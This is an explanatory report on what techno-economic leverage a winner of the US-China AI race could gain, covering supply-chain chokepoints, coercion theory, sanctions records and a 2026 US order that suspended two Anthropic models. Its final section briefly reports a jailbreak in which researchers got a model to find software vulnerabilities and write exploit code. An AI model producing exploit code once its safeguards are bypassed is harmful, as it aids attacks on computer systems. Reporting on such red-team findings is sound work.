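# Techno-economic leverage: what a rival power could gain by winning an AI race

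## What is techno-economic leverage, and what would losing an AI race mean?

Techno-economic leverage is the power one country gains over another by controlling technology, or wealth built on technology, that the other cannot cheaply replace. Governments use it by granting, withholding or pricing that technology to win concessions, such as better trade terms or a promise not to sell to someone else. The idea has become central to arguments about the artificial intelligence (AI) race, in which the United States and China compete to lead in building, using and supplying the technology. Some commentators warn that the winner could coerce the loser, which would require the winner to have something the loser needs and to be able to withhold it without too much harm to itself.

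### When a lead becomes leverage

Leverage requires three conditions. First, the leading country's government must be able to withhold supply, which means controlling the suppliers by law or in practice. Second, the other country must face a high exit cost, which is the harm it would suffer by moving to the best alternative. Third, the leading country must be able to bear its own losses from withholding, which can include lost sales, retaliation, and customers elsewhere who start looking for a supplier they trust more.

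A country can be far ahead and still fail this test. In *Geopolitics of AI*, the research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much computing power in 2026 as its American rival Nvidia. Yet Nvidia has told investors that it is "effectively foreclosed" from China's data centre market, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. The US government had cleared one Nvidia chip, the H200, for sale to China, but the Chinese government made firms seek approval before buying it. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, cites remarks by the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, suggesting that Nvidia had sold none there. Threatening to stop H200 sales would win the US no concessions from the Chinese government, which is already blocking them.

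China's independence is partial and has been expensive. Domestic chips made up nearly 41% of the Chinese market in 2025, up from a tenth or less before 2023, according to Chan's testimony to a committee of the US Congress (*Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, 2026). But Epoch AI estimates that smuggled American chips supplied roughly a third of China's total AI computing power through 2025, and finds that Huawei still relies on stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory chips. The US therefore still has leverage over China mainly through things that China wants and cannot yet make in quantity.

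### Who leads in each layer

AI depends on a long supply chain. Refiners turn ore into the metals that electronics need. Equipment makers build the machines that print circuits onto silicon, and factories use those machines to make chips designed by other firms. Data centres house and power the chips, developers use them to train and run models, and other companies build applications on top. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* also counts energy, telecoms networks and connected devices such as drones and industrial robots. It argues that the usual short list of chips, cloud and models makes the US position look better than it is and leaves out areas where China is strong.

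Even on the short list, much of the American lead depends on other countries. The United States hosts 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country, but a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip inside them (Stanford HAI, *AI Index Report 2026*, 2026). TSMC ran its advanced production lines at full capacity in the second quarter of 2026 to meet demand for AI servers (The Tribune, *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*, 2026). Chipmakers also need lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML, which needs American components (Späth, *The Great AI Game*, 2026). The lead is more clearly American further along the chain, in cloud computing, where Google, Microsoft and Amazon hold more than half of the world market (CSIS, *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*).

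| Layer | Who leads | Measure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minerals | China | About 90% of rare earth refining | Späth |
| Electricity | China | New capacity equal to the whole US grid in four years | Chan |
| Chipmaking machines | Netherlands, with American parts | ASML supplies almost all lithography machines | Späth |
| Chip manufacture | Taiwan | TSMC has 72.5% of contract chipmaking; China's SMIC has 5.4% | The Tribune |
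| Chip design | United States | Nvidia's 2026 output is roughly 25 times Huawei's in computing power | Epoch AI |
| Data centres | United States | 72% of AI computing power since 2022 went to the US and about 10% to China | Epoch AI |
| Models, by revenue | United States | Six leading Chinese firms earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI | Epoch AI |
| Models, by downloads | China | Chinese open-weight models lead on the Hugging Face platform | Chan |
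| Applications | Disputed | Surveys of adoption contradict each other | CSIS |
| Factory robots | China | About 2.03 million in operation in 2024, against 0.39 million in the US | CSIS |

China is strongest at the two ends of the chain, raw inputs and physical machines, while the United States and its allies hold the middle. Rhodium Group concludes that only China has a credible path to a high degree of self-sufficiency across all the layers, because the Western position depends on several countries that need one another. For now, though, Epoch AI puts China's exposure to semiconductor supply shocks at 2.7 times that of the United States.

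No country is safe at every layer, and the US and Chinese governments have already used the layers they control. The United States restricts exports of chips and chipmaking machines. China has imposed export controls on gallium, germanium and heavy rare earths, all of which chipmakers need. RIETI's *AI Supply Chains* found that China's controls had not directly cut chip output at the time of its assessment.

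### What "losing" could mean

*Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, by Kahl and Mitre (July 2025), argues that the United States is in at least five races with China. The countries compete to invent the most capable systems, to build AI into their armed forces and intelligence agencies, to spread it through their economies, and to supply the world's AI infrastructure. The fifth is a race to the bottom on safety, which they say both sides should avoid. Kahl and Mitre saw a narrow American lead in invention and a much less secure position in the other races, so a country could reach the most advanced AI first and still lose the wider contest.

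For economic leverage, four kinds of losing matter, and they do very different damage.

The mildest way to lose an AI race is to reach a capability second. Chan judges that Chinese models trail American ones by several months or more. Such a delay gives the leader leverage only while it lasts, and only over people who can't make do with the older version.

A country can also lose by adopting AI more slowly than its rival, though it is hard to tell whether the United States or China is ahead. CSIS cites a 2024 survey in which 83% of Chinese organisations used generative AI, compared with 65% of American ones. It also cites Microsoft figures from November 2025, which put use at 26.3% of working-age people in the United States and 15.4% in China, although China has more users in total, at about 150 million to America's 58 million. China's "AI+" programme aims for 70% penetration of AI agents,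 applications and devices by 2027, a target Rhodium Group considers vague and hard to measure. Slow adoption reduces a country's output and could over time leave it poorer and weaker, but it does not by itself give a rival anything to withhold.

Losing foreign markets comes closer to what American officials now mean. As White House AI adviser, David Sacks defined winning as 80% of the world using the American "tech stack" and losing as 80% using China's, in a remark that Kahl and Mitre quote. But market share is a poor measure of leverage because it counts users who could easily switch along with those who can't. For example, anyone can download China's open-weight models and run them on their own machines, and Rhodium Group lists this irrevocable access among the reasons customers like them. Beijing gains influence and some business from the models' popularity, but there is little it can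 cut off. A country that runs its ports or factories on Chinese networks and robots, and needs parts and updates for them, is in a weaker position.

The gravest of the four outcomes, and the least certain, would be falling so far behind in wealth that the follower could never catch up. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* describes one way this could happen: if advanced models can speed up the development of their successors, the gap between the AI powers and everyone else could keep widening. Such a lead would raise exit costs in almost every industry at once.

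### Who would lose

The consequences of losing depend as much on which state loses as on how it loses. Späth argues that there are two contests. For the United States and China, being first at the frontier matters a great deal. Other states can usually get good enough AI without building their own frontier models, and their problem is managing a dependence they cannot escape.

A great power that loses the race stands to lose scale, and with it the ability to set terms for others. If the United States keeps its lead, China will have less computing power for training models and serving customers abroad. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's large data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of the world's biggest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. If China led, the United States would risk losing foreign income that its economy has come to rely on. CSIS notes that, excluding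 investment in information-processing equipment and software, American output grew by only 0.1% in the first half of 2025. American manufacturers would also need Chinese magnets, batteries and components for AI-powered robots and vehicles. But either country could retaliate if the leader withheld goods or services, and the harm this would do to the leader is the main protection a losing great power has.

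Being an ally of the leader offers only limited protection. According to Späth, Washington pressed the Netherlands to refuse licences for ASML's sales to China by threatening to cut off the American components in ASML's machines. All three conditions held, since the United States controlled the parts, ASML could not replace them, and much of the cost of compliance fell on a Dutch company whose largest market in 2025 was China. Allies also share in disruptions they did not cause, as when an American export-control order in June 2026 led Anthropic to shut off its Fable 5 model for all users. An ally could lose its freedom to trade with the other side and some control over its own digital economy. But it has some bargaining power, because the American lead would not exist without Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories.

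Third countries mostly lack even that. Segal warns that technology companies, not only governments, could cut weaker states off from data, computing power or models in a dispute over taxes or content rules. But these countries can often play two suppliers against each other, and free open-weight models give them a fallback that did not exist for many earlier technologies. A poor country that was never going to build frontier models loses little when someone else builds them first, unless one supplier becomes its only practical choice.

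The same tests give much the same result for a Chinese lead. Countries that depend on Chinese equipment would face the pressures that American allies face now, and the United States would be the one trying to build substitutes.

### Is it a race at all?

The Trump administration considers the stakes decisive. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 declared that the United States is in a race for global dominance, and argued that the country with the biggest AI industry would set the world's rules for the technology and benefit both economically and militarily. American Global Strategies, a consultancy that supports the plan, argues in *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China* that AI differs from nuclear weapons or precision-guided bombs because it can enter every sector, from finance to logistics, and that countries that fall behind will therefore depend on foreign technology and be "vulnerable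 to coercion". It also expects China to offer developing countries a complete set of AI products that would tie them to Chinese standards.

This is a good argument that doing without AI would be costly, but it gives weaker support to the claim that one country could cut off the supply while another is competing to sell it.

People who agree about the stakes also disagree about what to do with a lead. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has called for tighter controls on chips so that China does not build powerful AI first. Sacks prefers Chinese AI to run on American chips, so that China has less reason to make its own. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the split to different ideas of where the race ends, since strictly denying China chips makes most sense if a decisive breakthrough is close. Amodei would use American control of chips as leverage now, while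 Sacks would keep China dependent on them so that the US could threaten to cut off the supply later.

Graylin, who has spent decades helping American companies build technology businesses in China, doubts that the AI race has a finish line, because AI improves continuously and rivals copy each advance. Even the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years. Leading Chinese models perform within a few percent of American ones at about a tenth of the price, so the advantage passes to whoever uses AI best. Graylin adds that denying China technology weakens American leverage, because a China with its own suppliers has less to fear in the next negotiation. The Nvidia case supports this. So far there is less support for the claim that models are becoming a cheap commodity. Combined annualised revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion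 by August, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026), which suggests that many customers will still pay for the best models.

Other critics look at who benefits from talk of a race. Transformer describes technology companies invoking China to win defence contracts and fight regulation. One example is a campaign website, paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, that told Californians a state AI safety bill would let China take the lead. (Transformer discloses that its main funder has close links with Anthropic.) A self-interested argument can still be correct, so China's own plans are more telling evidence. The AI+ programme does not mention artificial general intelligence, the human-level or better AI that many American laboratories are pursuing, and Chan finds Chinese policymakers more interested in efficiency, adoption and robots. Chinese companies'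 goals can differ from the government's. Rhodium Group reports that the founder of Zhipu AI, a leading developer, recommitted the company to general intelligence in a July memo to staff.

The legal scholars Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, reject the idea of a race. Most other doubters do not go that far. They dispute the idea of a single finish line and a permanent winner, and on present evidence they are right. Graylin, for example, thinks China is gaining ground in adoption and in foreign markets, and that this matters. How much a country could gain from a lead that is real but temporary, or confined to a few layers, remains an open question.

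The leader in an AI race could try to exert techno-economic leverage by cutting off or rationing AI models and cloud services, or by restricting the chips, machines and minerals that others need to build their own. It could also use its position as the world's main supplier to set prices and standards. If AI made it much richer than its rivals, it could offer or refuse investment, loans and access to its market.

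## How does dependence become bargaining power, and how often does pressure work?

Cutting off models, rationing chips and closing a market are different threats, but each works only if the country under pressure decides that refusing would do it more harm than giving in. Economists and political scientists have studied that decision since the 1940s, mostly in trade and finance. They can explain why control of a scarce product gives a government power, but economic sanctions have failed more often than they have succeeded.

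### When trade makes one side dependent

The modern study of the subject began with the economist Albert Hirschman's *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade*, published in 1945. Hirschman argued that trade had helped Germany gain its hold over its smaller neighbours before the war in two ways. Imports of food and raw materials made Germany itself stronger, which he called the supply effect. The neighbours also came to rely on German trade and would suffer if it stopped, which he called the influence effect. In 1938 Bulgaria sold more than half of its exports to Germany, but these made up only a percent or two of German imports. Both countries gained from the trade, but ending it would have hurt Bulgaria much more than Germany.

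Germany also paid its eastern neighbours more than the world price for their goods, which made other buyers less attractive. But *Economic interdependence, bargaining power, and political influence* (Wagner, 1988) points out that Hirschman denied such subsidies were necessary. Ordinary trade between a large country and a small one could create the same dependence without anyone planning it.

Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye distinguished two kinds of dependence in *Power and Interdependence* (1977). A country is sensitive to a supplier if an interruption hurts it before it can respond, and vulnerable if it would still be badly hurt after adjusting as well as it could. They imagined two countries that each import 35% of their oil. A price rise hits both equally at first, but the country that can switch to its own oil at moderate cost is much less vulnerable than the one that can't. Vulnerability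 is close to what writers on this subject call exit cost, and it matters more in a long dispute. A firm that lost its AI provider overnight would be sensitive but hardly vulnerable if it lost a week of work and then carried on almost as before with another model.

But being the less dependent side does not guarantee political influence. Wagner argues, against Hirschman and against Keohane and Nye, that a strong seller can already use its position to charge more. Suppose a supply of chips is worth $100 million a year more to a buyer than its next best option, and the seller charges enough to leave the buyer only $5 million of that. If the seller cut it off, the buyer would lose just $5 million a year. To win a political concession that costs the buyer more than that, the seller would have to lower its price, in effect paying for the concession. Wagner concludes that a government gains political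 influence only if both sides do better by trading economic benefits for political concessions than by bargaining over money alone, and that this does not depend on how lopsided the relationship is.

A country leading an AI race would therefore face a trade-off between profit and influence. If its companies charged foreign customers all they were willing to pay, those customers would lose little if they were cut off, so its government would have little to threaten them with. In practice, companies can rarely charge each customer that much, so most would still have something to lose.

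Hirschman, too, came to think that the book had overstated the influence effect. In his 1978 essay *Beyond asymmetry*, he added that a dominant country has many other concerns, while a dependent one thinks about the relationship constantly and has strong reason to work its way out.

### Hubs, chokepoints and surveillance

These theories mostly describe pairs of countries. Farrell and Newman (2019) argued that globalisation had created another kind of power, because much of the world's money and information passes through a few central hubs. New users tend to join the payment system or platform that most others already use, which makes it more attractive to the next. Companies build these hubs to save money, but a government with legal authority over one can use it against other countries. Drezner (2020) defines this practice in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* as exploiting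 a position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage over others in it.

Farrell and Newman describe two ways a government can use its control of a hub. It can shut others out of the hub or penalise them for using it, which they call the chokepoint effect. It can also watch what passes through, which they call the panopticon effect. The US government has done both with SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks. After the attacks of September 2001, it used SWIFT's data to find organisations funding terrorist groups. In 2012 the United States and Europe pressed SWIFT to cut off Iranian banks, as Lawfare recounts.

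A state that has a hub on its territory also needs domestic institutions that let it use the hub for pressure. Farrell and Newman found that the United States could make internet companies hand over information but had no domestic institutions for ordering them to cut another country out of the network. With SWIFT, it could both obtain information and cut countries off, but only as long as its European allies agreed. The theory also does not apply to ordinary commodities that many suppliers sell without a shared network. Whether it applies to AI could depend on how customers use the models, since a company can monitor and cut off customers who use its servers but not those who run an open-weight model themselves.

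Scholars disagree about how long such power lasts. Keohane and Nye expected the imbalances to shrink as other centres developed. Farrell and Newman reply that hubs tend to become entrenched, because a challenger has to persuade many users to move at once. They accept, however, that networks may change in the longer term.

### The most that a target will concede

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Framework for Geoeconomics*, turned these ideas into a formal model. Its main actor is a hegemon, which here means a country that can coordinate threats by many of its companies at once. The hegemon has no legal control over foreign firms and governments, so they obey only if obeying leaves them better off. The condition can be written simply:

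value of cooperating − cost of the concession ≥ value of refusing

The largest concession a hegemon can obtain is the gap between the value to the target of cooperating and the value of refusing. The hegemon can widen this gap by making cooperation more rewarding or refusal more painful. If it asks for more than the gap, the target will refuse, however unequal the two countries are.

The model's central result is that a hegemon should combine as many of its threats as it can. For example, a government that wants to borrow 10 units could keep the money by defaulting. If default would cost it only its access to future loans, worth 6, it would default, so nobody would lend to it. But if the lender's country, the hegemon, would also stop selling it machinery worth 8 in the future, default would cost it 14, and the loan would be safe to make. The larger penalty makes the borrower better off by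 letting it get the loan, and the hegemon can demand part of that gain as a political concession.

*Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2025) describes China's Belt and Road Initiative as a bargain. The programme packages loans to developing countries with infrastructure and trade, and Chinese lenders often expect favours in return, such as votes at the United Nations or a refusal to recognise Taiwan. An AI leader that also provided a country's cloud computing, chips and credit could make the same kind of bargain.

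In the basic model, a country that refuses the hegemon's package keeps its existing trade and loses only the extra benefits. An extension lets the hegemon also cut off that country's supplies, which is closer to what people fear from the winner of an AI race.

The hegemon may gain far more from a concession than the target loses by making it. When the United States pressed European firms to stop using Huawei's telecoms equipment, each firm considered only its own cost of switching. But telecoms technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it, so every firm that dropped Huawei's equipment made it less attractive to others, including firms in countries that Washington could not press directly. The three economists call the largest private cost a hegemon can impose "Micro-Power", and the value it gains from the resulting changes "Macro-Power".

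A hegemon must also decide whether to threaten governments or firms. Washington pressed the Dutch government to block ASML's sales to China, but it could have pressed the company directly. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion*, show that firms are easier to play off against one another, because each ignores how giving in weakens the others. A government considers that effect, but it can still be worth targeting because it has authority over the whole economy. To change the behaviour of an industry that does not depend on it, the hegemon can then threaten one that does.

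All of this assumes that the hegemon would carry out its threat, even though its own companies would lose sales. A hegemon that deals with many countries may accept the loss to show the others that it is serious. The formal models can avoid this problem by assuming that each target is too small for the lost sales to matter. That assumption is reasonable for a threat against a small economy, but not for threats between the United States and China.

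### Why the last few per cent of control matter most

The value of refusing depends on what else the target can buy. Economists often describe a buyer's options with a price index, which is the cost of one unit of the best available mix of suppliers. If supplier i charges a price p and has a weight a in the buyer's needs, the index is

P = (Σ aᵢ pᵢ^(1 − σ))^(1/(1 − σ))

Here σ measures how easily the buyer can substitute one supplier for another, and a higher number means easier substitution. Each supplier's share of the buyer's spending equals its share of the sum inside the brackets. If suppliers with a combined share s disappear, only 1 − s of the sum remains, and the price index rises by the factor

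(1 − s)^(−1/(σ − 1))

The formula holds when σ is greater than 1. When σ is 1 or less, the buyer needs every input, so losing any one of them stops production.

| Share of spending cut off | σ = 2 (harder to substitute) | σ = 3 | σ = 6 (easier to substitute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.41 | 1.15 |
| 80% | 5.00 | 2.24 | 1.38 |
| 85% | 6.67 | 2.58 | 1.46 |
| 95% | 20.00 | 4.47 | 1.82 |
| 99% | 100.00 | 10.00 | 2.51 |

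With σ at 3, a buyer that loses half of its supply by value pays 41% more for what it needs. If it loses 80%, it pays 2.24 times as much, and if it loses 95%, 4.47 times as much. Moving from 80% to 95% increases the hegemon's share by less than a fifth, but it cuts the buyer's remaining supply by three-quarters, which doubles the buyer's cost after a cutoff.

A small alternative can therefore do a lot to protect a country. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World*, apply this point to finance, where the United States and its allies provide 80% to 90% or more of the services that many countries use. They calculate that much of the damage to American power would come as a Chinese alternative grew from 1% to 10% of the market, and that further growth would matter progressively less. China's small market share is thus less reassuring than American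 officials take it to be. They think this helps to explain why the financial sanctions of 2022 had a fairly muted effect on Russia, which had spent the years since its 2014 invasion of Crimea developing a domestic payment system and connecting to Chinese ones.

The same arithmetic gives another reason to combine threats. If two suppliers each have 40% of the market and σ is 3, losing one of them raises the buyer's costs by a factor of 1.29. Losing both raises them by a factor of 2.24, because each was the best replacement for the other.

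Leverage can shrink quickly while the leader still has most of the market, as the growth of China's own AI chips roughly illustrates. Their share of the Chinese market rose from at most a tenth before 2023 to about 41% in 2025. With σ at 3, losing all foreign chips would have multiplied China's cost of computing by at least 3.16 before 2023 and by 1.56 in 2025. These figures are not forecasts. A sudden cut-off would do more harm than they suggest, because the formula assumes that the remaining suppliers can sell any amount at today's prices, and Chinese chipmakers cannot expand that quickly.

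A high price for one product also does limited harm if the product is a small part of the economy. In *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2024) measure a hegemon's power by how much the target spends on a sector, how much of that spending goes to the hegemon, and how easily the target could switch. In their model, if AI services made up 2% of a country's costs, multiplying their price by 4.47 would raise total costs by about 3%. If AI made up 20%, total costs would rise by about 35%. A near-monopoly on AI would therefore give much more leverage in an economy built around AI than in today's. The exception would be any task that firms could not do without AI, even briefly, because spending shares understate how much depends on it.

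Few products pass all three tests. A hegemon gets little power from most industries, because it controls too little of the supply or because good substitutes exist. The economists applied their measure to whole countries and found that American power came mainly from financial services, while China's came much more from manufactured goods. That makes finance a closer precedent for an American AI chokepoint than most kinds of trade, but finance took decades to become so concentrated.

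### What changes when there are two suppliers

The United States and China each limit the other's power over other countries by giving those countries an alternative supplier. *The Great Game* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models two hegemons that trade with each other while competing for influence over everyone else. Each has an upstream product, such as chips, that it can sell to its rival. Each also uses both countries' upstream products to make a downstream product, such as AI services, that it sells abroad. The hegemons first decide how much to tax or restrict their upstream sales to each other. Each then makes demands of other countries and threatens to withhold its downstream product if they refuse.

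When the United States sells chips to China, it earns money but also improves the Chinese AI services that third countries could turn to if Washington cut them off. The model predicts containment when the two countries' AI services are close substitutes. Each hegemon then restricts sales to its rival and presses third countries to avoid the rival's products, because the power it gains outweighs the profit it loses. If the two countries sell very different things, a stronger rival does little to weaken the hegemon's threats, so the hegemons do better to accommodate each other and concentrate on profit.

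This is an argument for chip export controls that has nothing to do with weapons. It also suggests that controls should become more attractive as Chinese models catch up with American ones, because buyers can then switch between them more easily.

Countries that can buy from both hegemons may gain from the rivalry, because the hegemons' opposing demands partly cancel out and each has a reason to make its own products attractive. These countries can be worse off if the hegemons accommodate each other. They also lose if one hegemon makes the other's products more expensive, because their fallback gets worse.

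Graylin and other critics of export controls expect China to respond by learning to make its own chips. The model in *The Great Game* leaves out this objection, the main one to containment, because it gives each hegemon a fixed supply of its upstream product and a fixed recipe for turning upstream products into downstream ones. In the model, a China denied American chips can only pay more. *The Great Game* therefore shows why a leader would want to contain its rival, but not whether the policy would still benefit the leader after ten years of Chinese investment.

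### How often has economic pressure worked?

The best-known count of how often sanctions succeed comes from *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott. They gave each case two scores from 1 to 4, one for how far the target did what was asked and one for how much the sanctions contributed, and called it a success if the product was 9 or more. The third edition, from 2007, covers 204 episodes since the First World War and counts 70 successes, or 34%.

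Success depended heavily on the size of the demand. Governments that wanted a modest change of policy succeeded in 22 of 43 episodes, while those that wanted to stop a military adventure succeeded in only 4 of 19. Attempts to change a regime, weaken a country's armed forces or win some other major concession worked about three times in ten.

In 1997 the political scientist Robert Pape re-examined the 40 successes that an earlier edition had counted among 115 cases. He accepted a case only if the target had conceded and nothing else, above all military force, explained the result better. Five met this test. Of the other 35, force had settled 18, the target had not conceded in 8, 6 were trade disputes rather than sanctions, and 3 were unclear. This lowered the success rate from about a third to less than 5%.

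Elliott replied that Pape had set the bar too high, because governments usually combine sanctions with other kinds of pressure and the original study had tested only whether sanctions made a real contribution. Pape's count is the better guide to whether economic pressure can replace force in a serious security dispute. But it excludes trade disputes, so it is a poor guide to techno-economic leverage, which governments often use to get better trade terms. For such demands, the success rate of about one in two for modest goals is probably more relevant.

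Both counts also consist mainly of sanctions that governments imposed, so they miss many threats that worked without being carried out. Suppose a government makes 100 threats. Forty targets give in at once, and the other 60 face sanctions, after which 15 concede. A researcher who looked only at imposed sanctions would find a success rate of 25% (15 of 60), when the true rate was 55%. The more persuasive the threats are, the lower the success rate of imposed sanctions looks, because only the most stubborn targets are left.

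Later researchers tried to correct for this selection problem. Drezner's 2003 article *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* found that many American attempts ended at the threat stage, and that these produced larger concessions than the attempts that went on to sanctions. The Threat and Imposition of Sanctions project, led by the political scientist Clifton Morgan, has collected 1,412 episodes between 1945 and 2005, including threats that governments never carried out and the trade disputes that Pape excluded. Coercion generally looks more effective in studies that include threats than in studies of imposed sanctions alone.

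Even these data miss cases in which a country gave way before anyone threatened it, because it could guess what would happen, and threats that a government never made because it expected them to fail. The first omission makes coercion look weaker than it is, and the second makes it look stronger. Clayton and colleagues have tried to fill part of the gap by using language models to read earnings calls and analysts' reports, where executives discuss pressure that has not yet become policy.

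The record is also thin on the cases most relevant to an AI race. A large part of it consists of the United States pressuring much smaller economies. There are few cases of one great power coercing another of similar wealth, and none of those involved a technology as widely useful as AI might become.

Governments sometimes impose sanctions to show disapproval, deter others or weaken an opponent, rather than to win a concession. American controls on advanced chips have mostly been meant to weaken an opponent. If they slow Chinese AI, they have achieved their purpose, even if the Chinese government never concedes anything.

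### Friends give in more easily than adversaries

In *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999), Drezner suggested why pressure so often fails where governments use it most. Countries that expect more disputes worry that a concession could weaken them in the next one and teach the other side that threats work. Countries that expect to remain on good terms worry much less about either.

An adversary may refuse a demand that a friendly country would accept, because it expects conceding to invite more demands. Suppose that access to a technology is worth 10 units to a country, and that it would lose 6 by making the concession demanded of it. A friendly country concedes and is 4 units better off than if it had refused. An adversary would also lose 6, but it expects to lose another 5 to further demands. Conceding would lose it 11 in total, so it refuses and accepts the loss of 10.

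Governments impose sanctions most readily on the countries least likely to make large concessions, which is the paradox of the title. A government will accept some harm to itself to hurt an adversary, particularly if the adversary will be hurt more. It is reluctant to damage trade with a friend, so it threatens friends rarely and usually when it has an overwhelming advantage.

Two Cold War cases fit the argument. During the Suez crisis, the United States threatened to sell sterling and block emergency loans while Britain's currency was under attack, and Britain agreed to withdraw its troops from the canal. When the United States withdrew funding for Egypt's Aswan dam, President Nasser moved closer to the Soviet Union, which could fund the dam instead. But Egypt may have been influenced as much by having that alternative as by mistrust of the United States. Friendly states usually have fewer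 alternatives as well as warmer feelings, so it is hard to tell which makes them comply.

If governments threaten their allies only when they are almost sure to win, the high success rate partly reflects which threats they choose to make. It does not mean that an AI leader could win concessions from its allies on any issue.

### Who would give in to an AI leader?

The theory and the record both suggest that a leader in AI would find its main rival the hardest country to coerce. The United States and China are large enough to buy much of what they need from domestic suppliers, and each can retaliate. Each also has good reason to think that one concession would lead to another. When China discouraged purchases of Nvidia's H200 chip, it gave up useful computing power but left Washington with less to withhold, which looks like the behaviour Drezner describes.

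The earnings calls that Clayton and colleagues analysed show the same division. Chinese firms responded to American controls on semiconductors by spending more on their own research and development. Western firms mostly reported complying with American demands to sell less of certain technologies to China. Companies have an incentive to say they obey the law, but the Dutch government's restrictions on ASML support the same conclusion.

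Pressure can work even on a rival. China won a suspension of new American export rules in late 2025 after threatening to widen its controls on rare earths, which the United States could not quickly replace. Drezner's argument is about the size of concessions, and a great power may well trade a regulation or a tariff for a supply that it urgently needs. It is much less likely to give up a territorial claim, an alliance or its own AI programme. The leader in an AI race should therefore expect to win only limited concessions from its rival, and only while it controls nearly the whole supply of something the rival needs.

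Allies are in a weaker position. Their companies have often built their systems around the leader's products, and their governments have not prepared for a cut-off because they did not expect one. Most American allies could use Chinese open-weight models if they had to, so *The Great Game*'s assumption that allies have no alternative supplier is too strong for AI. But switching might mean giving up security, quality or Washington's goodwill, which could deter them even when the model itself is free.

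The leader can use up this advantage. An ally that has given in once may expect further demands and start to calculate as an adversary does. The European Commission has adopted an economic security strategy to counter coercion, and euro-area countries are developing a digital currency partly to reduce their reliance on American finance. Each country that leaves makes the shared system less valuable to those who stay, which gives them a reason to leave too. In *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, Clayton and colleagues find that this process can leave every country worse off than if nobody had used coercion or prepared against it. They argue elsewhere that a hegemon can gain by binding itself to rules that limit its demands, because other countries will then feel safe enough to keep depending on it.

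If China led in AI, it could most easily pressure countries that relied on its loans, equipment and AI together. So far it has often applied pressure as a customer, for example by restricting imports of Norwegian salmon and Australian wine during political disputes. This pressure is weak when the seller can find other buyers. China could apply stronger pressure by threatening to withhold technology that its partners could not replace, but it would also face the same temptation to overuse such threats.

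## Can a country cut others off from its AI models?

The United States has cut foreigners off from AI models once. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using its two newest models, and within hours nobody could use them. Anthropic could comply so quickly because the models ran only on servers where it could switch them off. No government could cut off access to a model that people had already downloaded.

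### Hosted models and downloaded weights

Most people who use a leading American model never have a copy of it. The developer keeps the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its answers, on servers in data centres. A customer's software sends a request over the internet, and the servers run the model and return an answer. The developer can refuse any request, so it can cut off one customer, one country or everyone without needing access to their machines.

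A cut-off can also affect people who have no contract with the developer. Anthropic sells its models directly and through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and other companies build them into sales platforms, coding tools and automated agents. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to trace all such connections, because their systems might be sending requests to a banned model automatically.

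The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights as files. It can decline to publish the next version, but it cannot delete the copies on other people's computers. Users still need the hardware to run them. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). Even at half a byte each, those would fill about 1.4 terabytes of memory, so most users would have to rent access from a company with suitable machines. But the developer's government cannot block all access, because any such company in any country can host a published model.

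### The order of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners who use it to defend computer systems.

The Commerce Department's letter arrived three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter barred every foreign national from both models, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Kahn (2026) reported the shutdown in Fortune at 12:25 the next morning. Anthropic's older models kept working.

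On 26 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent a second letter exempting "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, according to the law firm Mayer Brown in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*. Anthropic then restored Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations that run and protect critical infrastructure, but Fable 5 stayed off. In a third letter on 30 June, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Lutnick lifted the requirement for both models. Fable 5 came back for users worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown.

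### Why the government acted

The government cited national security, but the first letter gave no details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives a fuller account. Researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic repeated the exercise with other models and found that several weaker ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested could write the same exploit code.

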